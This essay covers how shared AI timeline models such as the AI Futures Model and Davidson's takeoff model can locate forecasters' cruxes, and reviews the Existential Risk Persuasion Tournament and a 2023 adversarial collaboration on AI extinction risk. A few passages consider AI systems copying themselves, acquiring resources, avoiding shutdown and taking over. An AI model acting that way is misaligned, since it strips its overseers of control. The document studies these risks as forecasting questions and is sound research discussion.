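# Using shared AI forecasting models to find what forecasters disagree about

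## What it means to locate a disagreement about AI

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability and how quickly events will move after that. They survey experts, run prediction markets, extend measured trends and build mathematical models, and their estimates range from the next few years to well past the middle of the century. Some of the models are public, so anyone can open one in a browser, replace the modeller's numbers with their own and get a new date. Two people who disagree could therefore run the same model and look for the number that causes their results to differ.

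Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are a useful pair to try this on because they have a lot in common. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a research group, and both helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers within a few years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, meaning each thought AC was equally likely to arrive before or after his date. In a comment on the update, a reader asked what accounted for the difference and whether a few key disagreements lay behind it.

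A list of the differences between Kokotajlo and Lifland would not show how much each one contributes to the two-year gap between their medians. Both rely on measurements of the time horizon by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. If growth is steady, six doublings take 24 months at Kokotajlo's rate and 27 at Lifland's, so their disagreement about the doubling time explains only a few months of the two-year gap.

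### Cruxes and double cruxes

A difference that accounts for a disagreement is usually called a *crux*. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a technique for finding one, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught at its workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes a statement A, such as that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and another person denies it. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about. The believer must be willing to give up A if B turns out to be false, and the doubter must be willing to accept A if B turns out to be true. In Sabien's example, B is that uniforms reduce class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally, B is closer to something observable than A is. If it isn't, the pair can repeat the process from B to look for a statement C.

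Sabien counts finding B as progress, even though it doesn't settle the disagreement about uniforms, because the two people now agree on what A depends on and can look for evidence. In CFAR's version of the post, he also has them define their terms first, since some disagreements disappear once the ambiguity is gone.

Forecasts fit this scheme imperfectly, because the answer to one question usually shifts a forecaster's date by months or years and seldom overturns it. Sabien allows for this by counting it as a disagreement when one person is at 60% on a claim and another is at 90%. He also mentions pairs who have no single crux but something like eight smaller ones, any five of which would be enough. For forecasters, then, a crux is a question that two people answer differently and whose answer would change at least one person's conclusion. It is a double crux if the answer would change both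 conclusions.

People sometimes forget that a point is a crux only if forecasters differ on it. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, applied a similar definition to language models that forecast the same event many times. When the event was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the airline's cash would not be a crux if the models assessed it the same way in every forecast, however much it mattered to the answer, but a rival airline's recent bankruptcy would be one if they gave it more weight in some forecasts than in others. The researchers also had the models predict their cruxes in advance, for 59 basketball games and 15 questions from a public forecasting site, and the predictions bore little relation to the points on which the forecasts later diverged. The study did not test people, who may be better at identifying their own cruxes,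 but it is a reason to want a method that doesn't depend on asking forecasters what their cruxes are.

### How a forecasting model turns inputs into a date

An explicit forecasting model has inputs, equations that combine them, and an output. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published one small enough to work by hand. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a software engineer, to predict when AC will arrive. At an uplift of 2x, an engineer finishes two days' work in one. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows in the model is uplift minus one.

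The model has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at the moment AC arrives. With U for uplift, the equation is:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂ [(U at AC − 1) ÷ (U today − 1)]

Under Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts AC in about May 2028.

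Anyone who doubts an input can change it and see how much the forecast changes, which is the model's *sensitivity* to that input. Present uplift is a good input to test this way because estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound because METR thought the figure was too low. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic averaged 4x, though staff there may well overrate the help they get. With the other two inputs fixed, the model forecasts 13 months until AC at 4x and 44 months at 1.04x.

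Few forecasters would stake much on a single value for any of these inputs. They can enter a range for each one instead, and a computer then draws one value at random from every range, works out the date, records it and starts again, thousands of times. Modellers call this a Monte Carlo simulation. Here are five draws, with values invented for illustration:

| Uplift today | Doubling time (months) | Uplift at AC | Months until AC |
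|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 25x | 28 |
| 1.25x | 5 | 20x | 31 |
| 3x | 3.5 | 15x | 10 |
| 1.5x | 7 | 32x | 42 |
| 2x | 5 | 20x | 21 |

Two of the five draws reach AC within two years, so the probability on this tiny sample is 40%. The median is 28 months, because two draws fall below it and two above. With thousands of draws, these shares approximate a full probability distribution. But using the median of each input (2x, 5 months, 20x) gives 21 months. A forecaster's median date can differ from the date their median inputs give, which is easy to overlook when two people compare numbers.

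Larger models work on the same principle. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a "playground" where visitors can enter their own parameters for a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, one input concerns how quickly trained judges can tell machine-written text from human-written text. Based partly on an internal poll, the modellers entered it as a range with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. They called it perhaps their most subjective parameter. The simulation's output curve looks equally smooth whether an input is a measurement or a guess with a thirtyfold range.

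Many of these models track progress in *effective compute*, which is the computing power that goes into training an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Doubling either one doubles effective compute. The AI Futures Model, the full model that Kokotajlo and Lifland share, tracks progress this way.

### Four places where a disagreement can lie

Two people forecasting an outcome can mean different things by it. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, the host asked why *AI 2027* predicted superhuman AI so soon. Lifland first asked what he meant by superhuman, because the answer depends on the milestone. He recalled that when they began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for AI that could do more or less all human work, and perhaps 2030 for superintelligence. *Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans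 at virtually all cognitive tasks, including chess, tax law and medical diagnosis.

The *takeoff* is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. Forecasters disagree about its speed as much as about when it will start. Lifland describes a loop in which more capable AIs do faster research, which makes them more capable again. In *AI 2027*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

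Forecasters can give very different dates because they mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report also includes a hypothetical example in which a computer scientist predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, since the computer scientist is predicting when a capability first appears and the economist is predicting when it has its effects.

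Even Kokotajlo and Lifland may not have been answering the same question in April. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that its forecasters had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters were assuming the opposite. This difference in assumptions could explain some of the two-year gap. All of the forecasters now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

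Differences in meaning don't explain every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Such people may disagree about the value of a quantity, such as today's coding uplift. A shared model is most useful for this kind of disagreement, because the milestone and the equation stay fixed while each person enters their own numbers. In principle, somebody could then measure the quantity and see whose number is closer.

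Disagreements about causal structure are harder to locate. The three-input model assumes a constant doubling time, but someone who expects AI to speed up AI research thinks the doubling time will shrink. Sarma and colleagues treat whether today's methods can reach human-level ability as arguably the central dispute in AGI forecasting, and someone who thinks those methods will stop improving before then expects the doublings to stop. Neither forecaster can express their view by choosing a value for a constant. If they instead pick doubling times of 3 months or 12 months to make the model give the dates they already believe in, the comparison will show a disagreement about doubling times that they don't have. To fix this, they have to notice the problem and then change the equations.

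People also differ in how much weight they give to formal argument. A forecaster can accept a model's definitions, inputs and equations and still not believe the resulting date. An earlier model by Lifland and his colleagues gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly more demanding than AC. Lifland's own forecast was 2030 because he distrusted the model in ways he could not specify, and he now thinks 2030 was the better answer. In August he again chose a later date than the model's output, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo's date was only one month earlier than the model's output. Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with them, thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. These are *out-of-model adjustments*, changes that a forecaster makes to a model's output before stating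 a final view. Critics who think trend lines carry no information about unprecedented technology are also making an out-of-model adjustment, and a very large one.

A model that outputs dates cannot locate disagreements about values. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decisionmakers can accept the same forecast and still choose different policies because they weigh the harms and benefits differently. Such disagreements may well be the ones that matter most in politics.

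### Localisation and convergence

Any attempt to use a model to work through a disagreement can be tested for *localisation* and *convergence*. Localisation means that both parties can name the quantity they disagree about. Convergence means that their forecasts move closer together.

Suppose Ana and Ben both use the three-input model, and both accept 2x for uplift today and 20x at AC. Ana thinks the doubling time is 5 months, which gives 21 months until AC, while Ben thinks it is 10 months, which gives 42. If Ana enters Ben's doubling time, she gets exactly his date, so they have located their disagreement about as well as anyone could. They then compare evidence, but each finds the other's unpersuasive, and their forecasts remain 21 months apart.

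Forecasters can also move closer together without locating their disagreement. The AI Futures Project calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys that uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo set his median doubling time at 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that the doubling time is longer. That may be sensible, but it didn't require anyone to find out why Lifland's and Greenblatt's estimates were higher.

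New evidence can also move two people's forecasts a long way without bringing them much closer. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each moved by about a year and a half, largely because of the same new data, and the gap between them shrank by a few months at most.

Comparing final dates doesn't help much either. In the discussion under a forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a third forecaster claimed to be between the two men. After looking more closely at the numbers, the forecaster reported being close to Lifland, with an earlier date for AC and a later one for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another reader had already asked for something more useful, the forecaster's median values for all the model's adjustable parameters.

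Convergence is the harder test. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-run questions, still disagreed substantially with domain experts about AI risk after months of structured deliberation. This result doesn't show whether the two groups had identified the source of their disagreement.

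## What tournaments and adversarial collaboration found

The tournament that Sarma and colleagues cite is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats were to kill a large part of humanity. Scott Alexander described the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. It was meant to combine the superforecasters' skill at prediction with the experts' knowledge of their fields, so that with enough discussion and some prize money the two groups would converge on good answers. However, the two groups hardly changed their forecasts about AI.

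The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, swaps these numbers, but the results table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a serious danger, so the experts may have been more worried about AI than a random sample of AI researchers would be.

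Participants went through four stages, starting with individual forecasts, which they then refined in teams. Each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for good written arguments to encourage people to improve each other's forecasts as well as their own.

The organisers could not easily reward someone in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for every question about a year after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and closer predictions earned higher scores. This encourages people to listen to the other side, although someone could score well by knowing a lot about forecasters and very little about AI.

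Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI, where a catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left:

| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
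| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The median expert thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the journal version of the results, that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

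The pattern in the forecasts also has a more innocent explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The misjudgement of other people's views is better evidence for the researchers' account, but it could come from spending time with people who agree with you. Hadshar notes a similar effect among the superforecasters, who beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

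A survey after the tournament asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely extinction was by 2100, and how likely it would be if AGI arrived by 2070. If the two groups disagreed mainly about when AGI would arrive, their forecasts should be much closer on the second question. The superforecasters who answered gave 0.225% and 1%, and the AI experts gave 2% and 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' on the first question and six times on the second, but the gap in percentage points grew from 1.8 to 5. So timelines seem to explain some of the disagreement, but the two groups also differed a lot about what AGI would do. Only about 20 AI experts answered these questions, and the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had.

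The groups were closer on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they divided a $50 billion budget from scratch in the survey after the tournament.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some readers blamed the tournament's design for the lack of convergence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes several of them. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to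 argue that AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people disagreed. Another participant recalled that team discussion declined over the months.

The Institute therefore ran a second, smaller study in April and May 2023 that dealt only with AI. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had each put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. The researchers expected each of the eleven "concerned" participants, who included AI safety researchers, to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They found these participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that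 funded the project.

The work lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that participants could answer in about ten minutes each, and developed the most promising into four questions meant to take about an hour each.

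At the beginning and end, everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

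The debate probably did not cause all of the concerned group's five-point drop. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the policy response. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordinated limits on AI research seemed more likely than before. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original reasoning had left out, so the project may have contributed to that change. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species went extinct after humans appeared, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

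### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for why the groups disagreed. The first, Alexander's, was that they hadn't properly engaged with each other's arguments. In a final survey, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' account of the skeptics' case was close to the skeptics' own. Both included the arguments that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics did nearly as well at describing the concerned participants' case, listing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the incentives for developers to be careless.

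They missed the first argument on the concerned group's own list, though, which was that *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader pointed this out in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. The argument mirrors the skeptics' first one, and a person's forecast will depend heavily on which of the two they start from. Multiplying the probabilities of a series of doubtful steps gives a small number, so whichever outcome is assumed to require such a series, extinction or survival, will seem unlikely. Listing an opponent's arguments also takes less understanding than reasoning from them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer to develop. They call their evidence against this explanation moderate, which seems right.

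Different expectations about what would happen by 2030 explained little of the groups' disagreement. For the most part, they didn't agree more when they supposed that a particular development had happened, and the participants' own forecasts implied that the best single question would close only about 5% of the gap. That question asked whether METR or a similar organisation would find AI capable of copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics who distrusted theoretical arguments would take a real demonstration seriously, and concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress went by without one. On most other topics the groups wanted different information. The concerned participants cared most about research on making AI systems safe, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Neither group expected to learn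 much from the near-term economic effects of AI.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already averages out to 0.1%. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned participant may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. Agreeing on the wording wouldn't remove this difference, because what each person pictures already depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Participants in the study were also never asked what they would believe if several surprising things happened together, which might change their views more than any single development.

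The researchers found the groups' different long-run expectations to be the most informative explanation for their disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

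This result shows where the disagreement lies more clearly than any other in the study. It points to the interval between AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work and AI that runs the world, and it rules out the explanation that skeptics expect little from AI. Some skeptics explained the interval by saying that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. These reasons may not account for 350 years, and the Institute lists the gap among the things it still can't explain. Researchers could investigate it by asking the skeptics when they expect superintelligence. If they expect it this century, the disagreement is about how AI would gain power. If they expect it much later, takeoff speed is a large part of the disagreement.

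The groups also came close to agreeing about the next thousand years. The researchers asked about several bad outcomes, including extinction, AI causing the population to fall by half, and AI reducing average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

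The question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so it is hard to know which one brought the groups together. The survey after the tournament suggests that the period matters. When participants assumed AGI by 2070, moving the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 raised the superforecasters' median from 1% to 3% and the experts' from 6% to 7%. Agreement about a thousand years shouldn't count for much by itself, since nobody has a record of forecasting over such periods and many participants stressed their uncertainty. But it does suggest that the skeptics doubt that the danger will come soon more than they doubt that it exists. Several of them objected to being described as unconcerned, and one said that a 1% risk counted as high.

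Finally, the groups may have had different views of the world. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics thought such arguments had a poor record in forecasting.

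The evidence for this explanation is mostly what people wrote and said, and readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret it. One argued that to call it a difference in worldview, researchers would need to show that the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects too, since its members might just be making an exception for a conclusion they like. Another replied that the difference may come from the positions people were defending, because anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why history will stop being a guide, while a skeptic can point to the record. The first reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. The Institute says it would like to test whether the difference appears in other debates and whether trust in theoretical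 arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy. Until someone runs those tests, this explanation is the least certain of the four.

### Objections to the definitions

The definition of disaster affects all these numbers. In the 2023 study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that kept billions of people alive but powerless would not count, so one concerned participant could lower their forecast by shifting probability towards such a takeover without becoming any more hopeful. The Institute also asked about "AI takeover" separately, but it concedes that its definition may not match what people regard as a good or bad future.

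Estimates from outside the study can be even harder to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120, but he defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar notes that this is strictly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, so some of the gap between Ord's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes from the difference in definitions.

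In the 2023 study, however, definitions explain only part of the gap. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1%, roughly eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant said 32%. The skeptics clearly thought killing most people was much easier than killing everyone, but the groups were still 31 percentage points apart.

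The wording of the possible cruxes also drew complaints. In a comment on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader argued that one criterion was much harder to meet than those listed with it, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers if the model was designed to run on specialised hardware. Participants may therefore have read the question differently.

Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on the format of the question. When the tournament's researchers surveyed the public, asking for extinction risks as odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities and probably less susceptible to this effect, but it's a reason not to read too much into the difference between 0.10% and 0.12%.

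### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI performance, and both groups had underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
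| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030, and the superforecasters had expected it in 2035.

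The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of 38 questions, on which the two groups performed about equally well. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. The experts may simply have expected fast change in their own fields, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

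The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The people with the best short-run records therefore did not share a view of the long run that others could defer to. Most of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy had nothing to do with AI, so the result is weak evidence about whether people who are better at forecasting AI in particular are more or less worried.

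The four AI results count against the superforecasters' expectations about the speed of progress. They are weaker evidence against the superforecasters' view of extinction, because the survey after the tournament asked them to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, and their median probability of extinction rose only to 1%. A superforecaster could accept having been wrong by a decade about AI's progress in mathematics and still think that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone.

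More evidence will come in 2030, when most of the collaboration's questions and another group of the tournament's questions resolve. On one tournament question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's success on such questions should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

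### Whether the debate failed

If the goal was to bring the two sides' forecasts together, there is good reason to call both projects failures. The second project addressed several complaints about the first by covering a single topic, holding moderated calls and taking many more hours per person, but the skeptics ended up within 0.02 percentage points of where they began. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this casts doubt on how much rational debate can change people's views on AI risk. They suggest that worldviews people struggle to put into words, or motives unrelated to the evidence, may shape beliefs more than explicit arguments do. They also found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind signals new information, though it could also be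 conformity.

The researchers defend the collaboration by saying that it was meant to find out what drives the disagreement, and did. This defence has considerable merit, because the results make it hard to maintain two ideas that were reasonable before the study: that skeptics didn't expect powerful AI this century, and that they had never understood the case for concern. The researchers identified four main differences: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

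The study doesn't measure how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two groups' forecasts. It doesn't show, for example, whether a skeptic who adopted the concerned group's expectations about takeoff would raise their forecast from 0.12% to 0.5% or to 10%. One concerned participant described their forecast as a very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate, and even a careful forecast is hard to break down when the other side can't substitute its own numbers. The exercise located some of the sources of disagreement but failed to make the forecasts converge, and the Institute acknowledges that it had hoped to find cruxes that would close more of the gap.

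Little convergence is also fairly normal for this kind of work. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who took part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A comparison of forecasts would not show this kind of progress.

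*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* describes how Mellers, Yuan, Philip Tetlock and colleagues later used AI in a dispute about how much members of minority groups stand out to observers. Tetlock had also worked on the tournament and the 2023 study. AI might make it easier to summarise opposing views or propose tests, but extinction forecasts are still harder to test than claims about perception. Psychologists who disagree about perception can design and run an experiment together, whereas forecasters who disagree about 2100 have to rely on indirect evidence that each side may interpret differently.

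## Choosing a model that both sides can use

Before two people open a model, they need to check that they are forecasting the same thing. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians for AC, mid-2028 and mid-2030, look about twenty years earlier than what most experts expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from the same spring in which the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. But the panel was answering a question about a much more capable system. This table compares AC with the panel's AGI and with Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a later milestone in the AI Futures Model:

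| | AC | TED-AI | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it must do | All the coding at a leading AI project | 95% of remote jobs in the US | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | The project's human coders, working without AI | Top human experts | A 90th-percentile professional |
| Limit on cost | 5% of the project's computing power | Half of US AI computing power to do any tenth of the jobs | Five times the cost of human labour |
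| Must be on sale | No | No | Yes |

A company could have AC while its AI was still useless at tax law, and it wouldn't have to tell anyone it had AC. New capabilities can also take a long time to come into wide use. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades. Software can spread much faster than motors, though.

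The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held exactly these views would be 50% sure of AGI only by the date when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional forecast is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the unconditional median is probably in the late 2050s.

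The twenty-year gap between the panel's date and Lifland's therefore doesn't measure how much they disagree about AC. A panellist could accept AC in 2030 and expect AI to need another two decades to master everything else, in which case the disagreement is about takeoff. Lifland's median in December for the time from AC to superintelligence was only about two years, and TED-AI comes before superintelligence. Matching the milestones more closely would move his date by about two years, so the panel's other conditions and real disagreement would have to explain most of the gap.

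Some of the disagreement is certainly real, because the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a quantity that both groups use. It asked when an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success on METR's tests. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so eight hours was about 2.4 doublings away. Those doublings would take ten months at Kokotajlo's doubling time and eleven at Lifland's, so an AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. Before the survey closed, METR added an AI with a horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

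Costs can create an apparent disagreement too. One reader of the AI Futures Project's work imagined a world in which companies achieve AC in 2031 but can't afford to use it until 2035. Lifland replied that the definition of AC includes a cost limit, so he would say AC arrives in 2035 and a very expensive imitation in 2031. The two could agree about everything that happens in that world and still enter dates four years apart.

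### Three models with adjustable inputs

Once both sides have agreed on the outcome, they need a model that forecasts it. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), Epoch AI's GATE (2025) and the AI Futures Model (December 2025) all let users change the inputs, but they model different things. Their developers' settings also gave different dates. Davidson's model put AGI in 2040 when he released it, though newer data on computing and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

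Davidson divides the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks. The user sets how much training compute an AI would need to do all of them with 2022 algorithms. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. The user also sets the gap, which is the ratio between that amount and the amount needed to do the easiest 20% of tasks. Davidson's gap of 10,000 puts the 20% mark at 10³² operations. A third input sets how much more research improves software. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks. The model estimates when AI will be able to do 20% and then all of the tasks, and how fast it will move from one stage to the other.

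Epoch AI's playground for the model shows the results as graphs and summary tables. The website also has an analysis of 10,000 random draws and a ranking of which parameters matter most, which Epoch calls superficial. One early user had believed for about two years that AGI would need roughly 3 × 10²⁹ operations, about three million times fewer than Davidson's best guess. The user entered this number, doubled the returns to software research and cut the gap from 10,000 to 100. The model then predicted that AI would do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and that the takeoff would finish in mid-2028, around when the user had expected it. Because the user didn't choose the most important input to produce that date, the exercise is more informative than adjusting numbers until the answer looks right.

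Sarma and colleagues credit Davidson's model with making explicit the assumptions behind any forecast of takeoff speed. They also warn that its results depend mostly on very uncertain inputs for how quickly and how completely AI automates research, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested it. The model has no separate input for research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

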